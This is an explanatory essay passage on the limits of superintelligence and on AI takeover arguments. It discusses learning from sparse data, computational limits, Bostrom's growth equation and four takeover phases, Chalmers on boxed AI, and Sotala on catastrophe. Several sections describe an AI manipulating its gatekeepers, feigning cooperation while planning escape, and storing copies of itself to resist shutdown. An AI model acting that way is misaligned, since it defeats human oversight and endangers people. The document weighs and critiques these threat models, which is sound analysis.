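A lucky answer can do better. If you ask "Is it hypothesis number 7?" and the answer is yes, you have finished, but the answer will almost certainly be no, which rules out just one. A question to which the answer is yes with probability $p$ provides, on average,

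$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 when $p$ is one half. Yudkowsky accepts this limit, and adds that a repetitive message carries no more information than a compressed version of it, and that a bit tells you nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

A mind that makes poor use of evidence needs more of it. In the same comments, the pseudonymous writer gwern compared a mind that eliminates half the remaining hypotheses each day with one that eliminates only a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first needs 30 days and the second about 72. (gwern's own figures, 20 and 49 days, fit a million hypotheses.) The second mind takes about 2.4 times as long however many hypotheses there are. A superintelligence that used data a thousand times better than people do would have a far larger advantage, but nobody has measured how much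 evidence people waste.

Real hypotheses start with different probabilities. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could calculate and halves its starting probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments in the same way. A law that takes 1,000 bits more to describe than its rival therefore needs about 1,000 bits of evidence in its favour to become equally probable. One uncompressed webcam frame, 640 pixels by 480 with 24 bits for each pixel, contains 7.4 million bits, which helps explain why Yudkowsky thinks three frames could be plenty.

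But few of those bits may bear on the question. If $A$ and $B$ are two hypotheses and $D$ is the data, then

$$\log_2\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \log_2\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log_2\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The left side measures how strongly we should favour $A$ over $B$ after seeing the data. The first term on the right measures how strongly we favoured $A$ beforehand, and the last term is the evidence, in bits. If both hypotheses predict exactly the same picture, the last term is zero, however sharp the picture is. The falling-apple dispute is largely about how often this happens.

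### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the future of AI with Yudkowsky on their shared blog in late 2008, put more weight on what a mind already knows. In one post, *I Heart CYC*, he defended the view of Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher whose Cyc project was entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated clever design.

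If Lenat and Hanson were right, a mind with no prior knowledge is in the worst position to learn from a falling apple. Today's language models owe much of their ability to an enormous amount of human text, which fits Hanson's general point, though typing in facts by hand did not turn out to be the way to make AI more capable.

A blunter version appeared on Econlib (2013) when the e-book came out: "Observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination." Yudkowsky could agree with that, since he was arguing that a better mind would learn far more from each observation. A critic has to show that three frames don't contain the information he thought they did.

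### Three frames of an apple

The computational physicist and blogger titotal tried to show this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would find Newton's theory highly probable after three frames, and Einstein's reasonably probable after one frame of an apple and one of grass. The machine has no other information about the world, but titotal assumes it can work out how the image files encode a picture.

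The argument begins with what the machine could learn from a few frames of a falling apple. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre shift further than those near its edge, and some marks vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. The machine could infer from this that the apple is a solid object in three-dimensional space. A third frame shows whether the motion is changing. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest has fallen 5.4 mm by the second frame and 21.8 mm by the third. It falls 5.4 mm in the first interval and 16.4 mm in the next, so it is speeding up. The machine would get this result in pixels per frame, since it has no measure of how large a pixel is or how long a frame lasts.

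Three positions always fit some constant acceleration, so the machine would need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. The milder claim about one or two frames is therefore too strong, unless blur in the image reveals how fast the apple is moving. After a few more frames the machine would be confident, and further frames would add very little. titotal asks what the machine could learn from frame 2,001 that it had not learned from the first 2,000, and likens the extra frames to images from a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on.

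The machine has now worked out that the apple accelerates downwards, but not why. Newton's theory is that all masses attract each other. titotal lists other explanations that fit just as well: the camera might be on a steadily accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might simply accelerate until something stops them. To prefer Newton's explanation, the machine would have to suppose that there is an object outside the picture with some $10^{25}$ times the mass of anything in it and a centre millions of times further away.

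Putting two apples in the picture makes Newton's theory look worse, because they fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, this would move each apple about 1.3 millionths of a millimetre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently from leaving out the division by the apple's mass, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than this attraction does. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues that nobody makes such a measurement by accident.

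Even a machine that guessed that masses attract could not tell from the first three webcam frames whether the force follows an inverse-square law, follows an inverse-cube law or does not depend on distance at all. In Newton's law, the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so it grows slightly as the apple drops. Over the 21.8 mm that the apple falls in those frames, this increase shifts its position by less than the width of an atom.

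Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers needed long records of Mercury's orbit, which turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, roughly a hundredth of a degree. (titotal gives 38, the 1859 estimate.) They also photographed stars during a solar eclipse to measure how far the sun bends passing light, which is 1.75 arcseconds for light that passes the sun's edge. The grass doesn't help, because its shape depends on its density and on the biology that keeps it upright, neither of which shows in a picture. Colour doesn't help either, because a webcam records only totals for red, green and blue, not the full spectrum.

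When several laws predict the same frames, the preference for simplicity favours the shortest. "Everything accelerates downwards at the same rate" is shorter than Newton's theory, let alone Einstein's. titotal then admits that both pictures in the article are computer graphics, and that neither the apple's animation nor the grass contains Newton's or Einstein's law of gravity. A machine that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

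On simplicity, Yudkowsky's defenders can reasonably answer that Solomonoff induction favors laws that are short to state, even if they are slow to calculate with, and that Einstein's equation is short for anyone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. titotal's spaceship also resembles one of Einstein's own clues. In 1907 he saw that steady gravity and steady acceleration have the same effects because everything falls alike in both. A mind that had already explored curved geometry might quickly connect it to this clue.

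That makes the literal claim defensible, since Yudkowsky said only that general relativity would be under consideration. But so would many other theories, and three frames would not be enough to tell which was right. titotal says that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without having deduced them, and that what matters is whether the machine could use what it had learned. titotal has the stronger argument by that test, because an engineer cannot build much from a long list of possible laws, even if the true one is on it.

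### When the machine can read

To persuade its gatekeeper, a boxed AI would need to know about people, and general relativity would be of little use. In the comments on *That Alien Message*, a reader called Marcello listed what a video of a falling rock might reveal, including the density of the air and the fact that the camera's makers see in colour. Other readers objected that much of this assumes knowledge of planets, minerals and optics that the machine doesn't have. One added that the whole list would still fit a wide range of alien minds, so it would hardly narrow down how to manipulate them.

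Internet access changes this. Another commenter there, Polymeron, thought it would give the machine every quantity it needed for any practical purpose, and called it "Game Over". In Yudkowsky's story, too, the humans still don't fully know the aliens' physics when they get online, and they learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. titotal concedes that any real system would be far less constrained than one given only a few frames, and doubts that the limits of the few-frame system will reassure anyone. Current language models don't have to rediscover Einstein's theories, so the question is how much more they can find in what people have already recorded.

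The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *Thinkism*, an essay from late 2008, that thought alone would not be nearly enough. "Thinkism" is his word for the idea that thinking hard enough will solve any problem. He argued that no intelligence could discover how the human body works just by reading all the scientific literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. In his view, physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take time, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. A reader replied that scientists can increasingly experiment on a computer model, but Kelly had already written in the essay that someone still has to test the model against the real cell, at the cell's pace.

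Kelly seems right about the collider but too confident about the literature. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It depended on past experiments, since it learned from shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring. But it didn't need new ones, because those data contained more than people had managed to extract.

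### Calculations that grow too fast

A system can have all the information it needs and still be unable to work out the answer. Physicists know the equations that govern molecules, for example, but in quantum mechanics the particles in a group do not have separate states that a computer could store one by one. An exact description of $n$ particles, each with two possible states, generally takes $2^n$ numbers. Fifty particles take about $10^{15}$ numbers, which would fill some 18 million gigabytes. Three hundred take about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

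Each additional particle doubles the memory needed, so a computer with a thousand times the memory can handle only ten more. A superintelligence could not overcome this limit by thinking faster. It might find better approximations, as chemists routinely do, or build a quantum computer, which can represent such states directly. It could also make the molecule and measure it, though that would be an experiment.

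Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. If errors double every $\tau$ days, the initial error is $\varepsilon$, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $\Delta$, then the forecast lasts for

$$T = \tau \log_2\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

days. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise then extend the forecast by $2 \times \log_2 1000$, or about 20 days. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow faster than this, so the gain would be smaller.

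AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applied this to superintelligence in *Chaos and Intrinsic Unpredictability* (2023). Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), also written for the group, gives a more familiar example. Each time a pinball bounces off a round bumper, any error in its predicted position grows about fivefold. An error the size of an atom therefore grows to more than two centimetres after 12 bounces. No amount of intelligence would extend the prediction much further, because nobody can usefully measure a ball's position more finely than the size of an atom.

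Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, where its motion is simple, and aim again, so they don't need to predict 12 bounces. Similarly, a superintelligence that could not forecast the weather or a stock market might still choose plans that don't depend on them, or keep correcting its course. Correcting course requires observing and acting repeatedly, which the box is meant to prevent.

### Amodei's list

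Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, brought such limits together in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed the economists' idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and Amodei asked what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful. He named five things:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, hardware takes time to build, and each experiment often depends on the result of the one before.
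- Data. Particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubted that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.
- Complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Human constraints. Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits all slow things down.
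- The laws of physics. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and a chip has room for only so many transistors.

Some of these limits loosen with time. An AI might devise a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment, or design an instrument to collect the missing data. Amodei therefore expected other bottlenecks to severely limit intelligence at first, and intelligence to get around more of them later, though never all.

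He still thought the returns to intelligence in biology were high. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He believed that a small number of very able people make most such discoveries, and that having many more of these people would bring the discoveries sooner. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. A speed-up of about ten times would be enormous for medicine, but it is much slower than the pace in Yudkowsky's story.

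### The evidence of 2026

Mathematics needs no observations. The definitions and rules of logic already determine whether a theorem is true, so the only obstacle is the difficulty of finding a proof. Results in 2026 showed how much people had missed. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859 even though mathematicians already had all the necessary data. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, the community around Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it as correct.

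Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, one agent would have needed a century. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It doesn't show that real water can do this. Water is made of molecules, and the equations no longer describe it well at such extremes, so finding out what it does there requires observing it.

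AI has also overturned beliefs about what computers cannot do efficiently. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions with a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. One assumption was that the work of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network must grow essentially with the cube of the number of points. The new method lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. For a million points, this change alone saves less than 1% of the steps. So a limit that experts take for granted may not be real, though going beyond it may bring very little gain.

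Cryptography is where thought alone comes closest to giving someone power. An eavesdropper already has all the information needed to break many of the codes that protect the internet. An RSA public key, for example, contains a large number that anyone can see, which is the product of two secret primes. Only the difficulty of factoring that number keeps the primes secret. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026).

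The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said that there was no immediate threat to the public, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much an attacker could do. Still, the models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography by reasoning, without a laboratory or any new measurements. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, and even they will need months to replace the cryptography.

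Reasoning alone cannot break another kind of code, the one-time pad. The sender combines each letter of a message with a random letter from a secret list and never uses the list again. A five-letter coded message could stand for HELLO, LATER or any other five letters, and intercepting it doesn't change how likely each one is. The evidence term in the formula for comparing hypotheses is therefore exactly zero, and a superintelligence that had only the coded message would learn nothing from it except its length.

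Medical researchers still have to wait for their data. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, reported a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The women joined in 2021 and 2022, and the full results appeared in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. To count the cancers found between one screening and the next, the researchers had to wait about two years after each woman's scan. The AI group had 12% fewer of these cancers, a difference small enough to be chance. A better model could have read the scans more accurately, but the researchers would have had to wait just as long to find out who became ill.

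## From a clever mind to control of the world, 2008 to 2025

To gain any control, a system that finds a weakness in a widely used code still has to use it to break in somewhere, gain money or machines, and keep them once people notice. The takeover claim is that a superintelligence could do all of this. Supporters of the claim built much of their case on the argument that one project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

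### One project against the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over this in 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, with a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements secret. It will use each version of the tools to build the next until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

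The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of almost everyone and was using its own tools to make better ones, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

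Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead tends to grow if winning one round helps a competitor win the next, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if firms need each other's products, since a supplier then gains when its customer does. He thought leaks explained why farming and industry had spread among many groups, whereas one early form of life had apparently eliminated all others.

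Yudkowsky accepted these conditions but added others. One was that an AI could produce a better AI, which would then do the next round of work. Another was that some resources can have only one owner. Rivals can copy a good design, but an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI able to rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to make improvements, and he expected this to break with all earlier history. Animals produced by evolution hardly ever change how evolution works, and people still invent technologies with much the same brains as the first farmers had. One objection was that each further gain might take exponentially more effort. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had produced humans under roughly constant selection pressure, apparently without needing exponentially more time for each step.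 He acknowledged that this was only reasoning by analogy.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory. He argued that if the greatest leaps came from changes in how minds work, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three speedups looked similar in size. Yudkowsky also gave writing a large role in history, but Hanson pointed out that few early farmers could write and that what people wrote did little for farming.

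Hanson also thought change could be fast. He had estimated from past trends that the next great innovation might make the world economy double about every month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this growth would belong to one system or to a whole economy of firms that trade with each other. The history of tools so far supports Hanson's view. But no mind has redesigned itself, so history cannot settle what would happen if one did, and Yudkowsky had no precedent to offer.

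### Why a useful box must leak

A project might avoid the problem by keeping its AI sealed off. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers imagined running an AI inside a simulation whose laws of nature would keep anything done there from affecting the real world. He called this ideal a "leakproof singularity" and argued that it was impossible, or at least pointless.

He reasoned that an AI is useful or interesting only if it has some effect on us. At the very least, someone has to look at it, and looking lets information out. Its observers can also give it more access, and they have reasons to, since it might offer to cure diseases or end poverty. Even without a conversation, a superintelligence that had read human texts could work out how people think, then behave in ways that would lead its observers to release it.

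The builders would therefore also have to stop information from getting in. Chalmers warned that a superintelligence might learn something about its makers just from quirks in the design of its world. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, but he still recommended simulated worlds for early systems because he considered this safer than giving them bodies.

It is hard to dispute that a useful system must affect the world. The claim that it would almost certainly escape is much stronger, because some effects give a system far more scope to escape than others. A box that released only mathematical proofs that a simple program had already checked would be very useful to mathematicians, but the system inside would have little opportunity to flatter or bargain with anyone. Chalmers's argument is most convincing for systems that people want to use for open-ended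 advice.

### The growth equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the fullest case for the takeover claim. He began with humans, whose modest advantage in general intelligence over other animals led to language, technology and complex societies. The fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on them, and he argued that ours could depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

To estimate how quickly such a system might appear, he uses this equation:

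$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence and $dI/dt$ is how fast it grows. $O$ is optimization power, the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. $R$ is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Doubling optimization power doubles the growth rate, and doubling recalcitrance halves it. Bostrom gives no units for these and calls the equation qualitative.

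The effort comes from the system itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. At first, people do nearly all the work. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined. Suppose that after this point, we can ignore the human contribution and the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself, so that $O = I$.

If recalcitrance is a constant, $k$, the equation becomes

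$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad I = I_0\,e^{t/k}$$

where $I_0$ is the intelligence at the start. A more intelligent system improves itself faster, which makes it more intelligent still, and growth is exponential.

Now suppose that recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, so that $R = kI$. A system that is twice as intelligent then does twice as much work on a problem that is twice as hard:

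$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{kI} = \frac{1}{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad I = I_0 + \frac{t}{k}$$

Intelligence now grows linearly, by the same amount each year, so there is no explosion. The table shows growth when intelligence starts at 1 and $k$ is one year, and includes an intermediate case in which recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence.

| Recalcitrance | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
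|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| Rises with the square root of $I$ | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| Rises in step with $I$ | 2 | 6 | 11 |

Bostrom also works out a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. While people do the work, the system doubles its ability every 18 months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months. Ability has grown a thousandfold just under 18 months after the crossover, and at 18 months the formula makes it infinite. He notes that physical limits would stop this growth before then.

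The speed of the rise therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes, which nobody had measured. Bostrom thought it might be low around human level, because a project could buy more computers, and because a system that read as well as a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. He also borrowed Yudkowsky's suggestion that a village idiot and Einstein may be very close together on a scale that includes all possible minds. He thought a slow rise was possible but less likely than a fast or moderately fast one.

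The library example is dated because it assumes that an AI reaches human level before it has read much. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the start, so most of the gain from reading comes early. The suggestion about computers also works better for a system that runs on a cheap machine. Bostrom himself says that a program that already needed a supercomputer would be expensive to expand.

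Even exponential growth in intelligence need not bring exponential growth in power. If each doubling of cognitive skill lets a system achieve only a fixed amount more, exponential growth in skill produces only linear growth in what the system can achieve. The equation does not model these returns to intelligence.

### Benthall on prediction

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) criticised the argument by showing that growth becomes nearly linear whenever effort and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, even if people also contribute. He was wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, since Bostrom's book discusses how developers may use up the easiest improvements first. But Bostrom gives no worked example of this case, in which the explosion disappears.

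Benthall then asked how hard it would be to improve at one particular task, prediction. He chose it because almost any goal requires it, and because skills such as hacking and manipulation consist partly of predicting computers and people. He represented a predicting system with Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the earlier formula for comparing two hypotheses. The system starts with a prior, its first estimate of how probable a hypothesis is, and updates it as data arrive. The hypothesis might be that a gatekeeper would open the box in exchange for a cure, and the data everything the gatekeeper has typed so far. The system could improve its prediction in four ways:

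- **Accuracy.** It could follow the theorem more closely, but it cannot do better than calculate the answer exactly.
- **Speed.** It could find a quicker method of calculation, but its hardware sets a maximum.
- **The prior.** It could start from better beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them, because the prior is by definition whatever it believed before seeing the data.
- **Data.** It could learn more about the gatekeeper, but only by interacting with the gatekeeper.

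Benthall concluded that a system cannot improve its predictions very far by rewriting its own code. To improve further, it would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and how hard those are to get depends on its surroundings. He therefore thought people worried about AI should focus on who may collect and store data.

Benthall shows that limits exist, but not that they are close. Calculating exact probabilities over many hypotheses takes so much computing power that real systems use approximations, and a cleverer system might find much better ones. Bostrom also expected an AI to grow by buying hardware and reading the internet, among other ways. Benthall did not consider his argument decisive, but it does make the takeover claim harder to defend. In the usual version of that claim, a system becomes extremely intelligent and then uses its intelligence to gain power. If Benthall is right,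 the system needs some power over the outside world before it can become much more intelligent. The dispute over the falling apple concerned a similar shortage of data.

### Six superpowers and four phases

Bostrom did not think that intelligence turns into control all at once. He named six abilities that would help an AI take over. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, explains what each is for:

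- **Intelligence amplification:** making itself more intelligent.
- **Strategizing:** reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- **Social manipulation:** winning support and persuading people to release it.
- **Hacking:** stealing computing power and money, or breaking out of confinement.
- **Technology research:** creating weapons, surveillance or spacecraft.
- **Economic productivity:** earning money to pay for the rest.

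An AI might not start with all six, but one that was very good at AI research, for example, could use that to give itself social skills.

The takeover then has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI", which increasingly helps them improve it. In the second, the AI takes over most of that work and undergoes an intelligence explosion, gaining whichever superpowers it lacked. In the third, it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan and pretending to be cooperative. It escapes from its box only at this stage, if necessary. In the fourth, it acts openly, and might begin by killing the people who could oppose it.

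Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do together. An AI with all six superpowers would be in a position to take over, but the definition doesn't answer the harder question of how it could get them. This is clearest for economic productivity, because a system that out-produced the rest of the world combined would need vast numbers of factories or other assets, which no amount of cognitive skill supplies by itself. The word "superpower" makes it easy to switch, without noticing, from intelligence as cognitive skill to intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

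In a discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a share-trading AI that collected trillions of dollars and so gave its owners enormous influence. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader dominate them, and that anyone wanting shares would have to turn up in person and sign for them. The AI's profits depend on other people's willingness to keep trading with it, however well it trades.

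The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading guide quotes, objected to the comparison with animals. He pointed out that brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared, with no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to compare to us as a human does to a mouse, but Davis asked what would happen if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse. An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse, but it doesn't control how mice live. There may still be a threshold beyond which intelligence brings much more power, but a large gap in intelligence doesn't by itself show that it has been crossed.

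### How large a lead is enough

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other things large enough for "complete world domination". The holder could use it to form what he calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making body at the top. That body could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government.

Whether anyone gets such a lead depends on how many months ahead the leading project is and how fast its system improves. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one $L$ months behind the other, and ability doubles every $d$ months. The leader is then $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as its rival. With a six-month lead, the leader is only 1.26 times as capable if ability doubles every 18 months, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

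Leads of this length are common. Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union developed six technologies. The gap was 1 month for putting a person in space, 4 months for satellites and for intercontinental missiles, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 49 for the atomic bomb, and 60 for missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets.

A project might also win decisively even when its rival seems close behind. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to become a strong superintelligence. The leading project starts six months before the next and finishes at month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares this to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the leader starts downhill.

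The example assumes that the rival copies nothing useful, an assumption Hanson had disputed. Bostrom accepted that imitation helps followers, but added that a follower who falls too far behind might no longer understand what the leader is doing. He also thought an AI could keep secrets better than a company, since its parts would have no reason to defect. After 2022, writers extended this idea to large numbers of cooperating copies of an AI.

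Bostrom also expected that a powerful state, if it recognised what was happening, would nationalise a leading project at home, or steal or destroy one abroad. The four phases are therefore most plausible if the AI improves too fast for anyone to react, or if officials fail to understand what they are seeing. He thought officials could fail in this way, and noted that a few physicists had to make extraordinary efforts to get the American atomic bomb project started.

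A country or an AI with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, among others, wanted it to threaten or launch an attack to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The United States instead proposed in 1946 to hand nuclear technology to an international agency, and Stalin refused. Bostrom thought an AI might be less restrained. Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. An AI that valued each gain as much as the last might take a gamble that a government would refuse.

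### Power has a price

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans asked why an AI would have power in the first place. He used a standard example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which might turn everything on Earth into them. In his model, nobody trades. Everyone has a strength, $s$, from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest), and anyone can take everything from a weaker person. The AI starts with a strength of zero and no resources.

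If people of strength $s$ own resources $f(s)$, and it costs $c(y)$ to reach strength $y$, the AI chooses $y$ to make this as large as possible:

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

The integral adds up everything that people weaker than $y$ own. The AI keeps gaining strength as long as the next people it could rob own more than it uses up overpowering them.

Suppose the world contains 100 units of resources, spread evenly. If reaching strength $y$ takes $100y^2$ units, the AI does best at $y = 0.5$. It takes 50 units, uses 25 to become strong enough and keeps 25, while the stronger half of humanity loses nothing. If reaching strength $y$ takes only $40y^2$ units, the AI gains by robbing even the strongest person. It takes all 100 units, uses 40 and has 60 left for paperclips. The AI must also fund each step with what it has already taken, so robbing the weakest people must require almost no resources.

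Gans then assumed that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining more power requires one that specialises in acquiring it. This gives the paperclip AI the same problem that humans have with AI. The specialist has a different goal, would use more resources than the paperclip AI can spare, and would become stronger than its creator. Once switched on, it would take everything. A paperclip AI intelligent enough to foresee this would leave the specialist off. It could still safely use research AIs, which cannot seize anything, but it would have to trade for its metal.

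This conclusion assumes that an AI cannot improve itself directly. Gans says the danger would return if an AI could become more powerful while keeping its original goal, and that his paper cannot settle whether this is possible. The danger would also return if the AI could build a specialist that reliably shared its goal. A superintelligence might be better at this than people are, though Gans doubts that it would have much advantage over a more powerful AI. His argument also doesn't rule out the danger from developers who build a power-seeking AI themselves.

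The model also assumes that people cannot join forces, which makes takeover look too easy because the AI only needs to be stronger than the strongest individual. A real AI would face police forces, armies and companies, which is why Bostrom compared an AI's superpowers with the abilities of the rest of civilization combined. The model does show, however, that a clever system must give something up to gain power, and that it might decide the last part is not worth it.

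### Catastrophe without control

These arguments all concern whether an AI could gain control of the world. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, argued that this is too high a threshold for anyone worried about disaster. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to threaten a catastrophe, meaning serious global harm such as ten million or more deaths. An AI could cause that much harm without ever controlling the world, for example by destroying much of civilization and itself along with it.

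An AI would not need to be superintelligent to do this. It could be mediocre at most things if it had what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks, biological weapons or manipulating people. How much skill is dangerous depends on how well others can defend themselves. A pathogen that would devastate a country with poor defences might do little harm in one with good vaccines. In some positions human intelligence is already enough, since a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

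Sotala also questioned the idea that an AI would wait until it was sure to win. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success now and would have a 50% chance in a year, but there is a 95% chance that a rival AI will act first and ruin its plans. Waiting then gives it only a 2.5% chance, so it does better to act at once. Several weak AIs that reasoned like this could do great damage before people contained them.

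The AI also might not have to escape. Sotala lists reasons why owners might release an AI deliberately, including competition, criminal purposes, moral conviction, misplaced confidence and desperation. An AI could also be in charge in practice while officially confined. If a company's AI adviser had never been wrong, the managers might not risk their jobs by overruling it. Vinge's prisoner gained its freedom through helpful advice, but this adviser would not need to leave confinement to control the company's decisions.

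Showing that there are many routes to disaster answers critics who attack only the most dramatic one, but each route still needs its own evidence that it is likely. Sotala's conclusion also differs from the takeover claim, because causing a catastrophe can take much less power than governing what is left afterwards.

### Whether people could stop it

Some critics accept that a dangerous superintelligence is possible but expect people to stop it in time. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this view as an argument about checkpoints, or points where people could intervene. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it runs on, automated the whole economy, gave it access to weapons and failed to switch it off.

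The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a computer that could cause doomsday was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would want to keep them alive until machines could do all that work. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, suggested that if an AI tried to wipe people out, they would notice and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

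Swoboda and colleagues reply that any checkpoint that comes after a superintelligence exists would probably fail. It could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people and break into weapons facilities without anyone granting it access. It would expect people to try to switch it off, and could guard against this by storing copies of itself elsewhere or becoming so entangled with power grids and banks that a shutdown would cause chaos.

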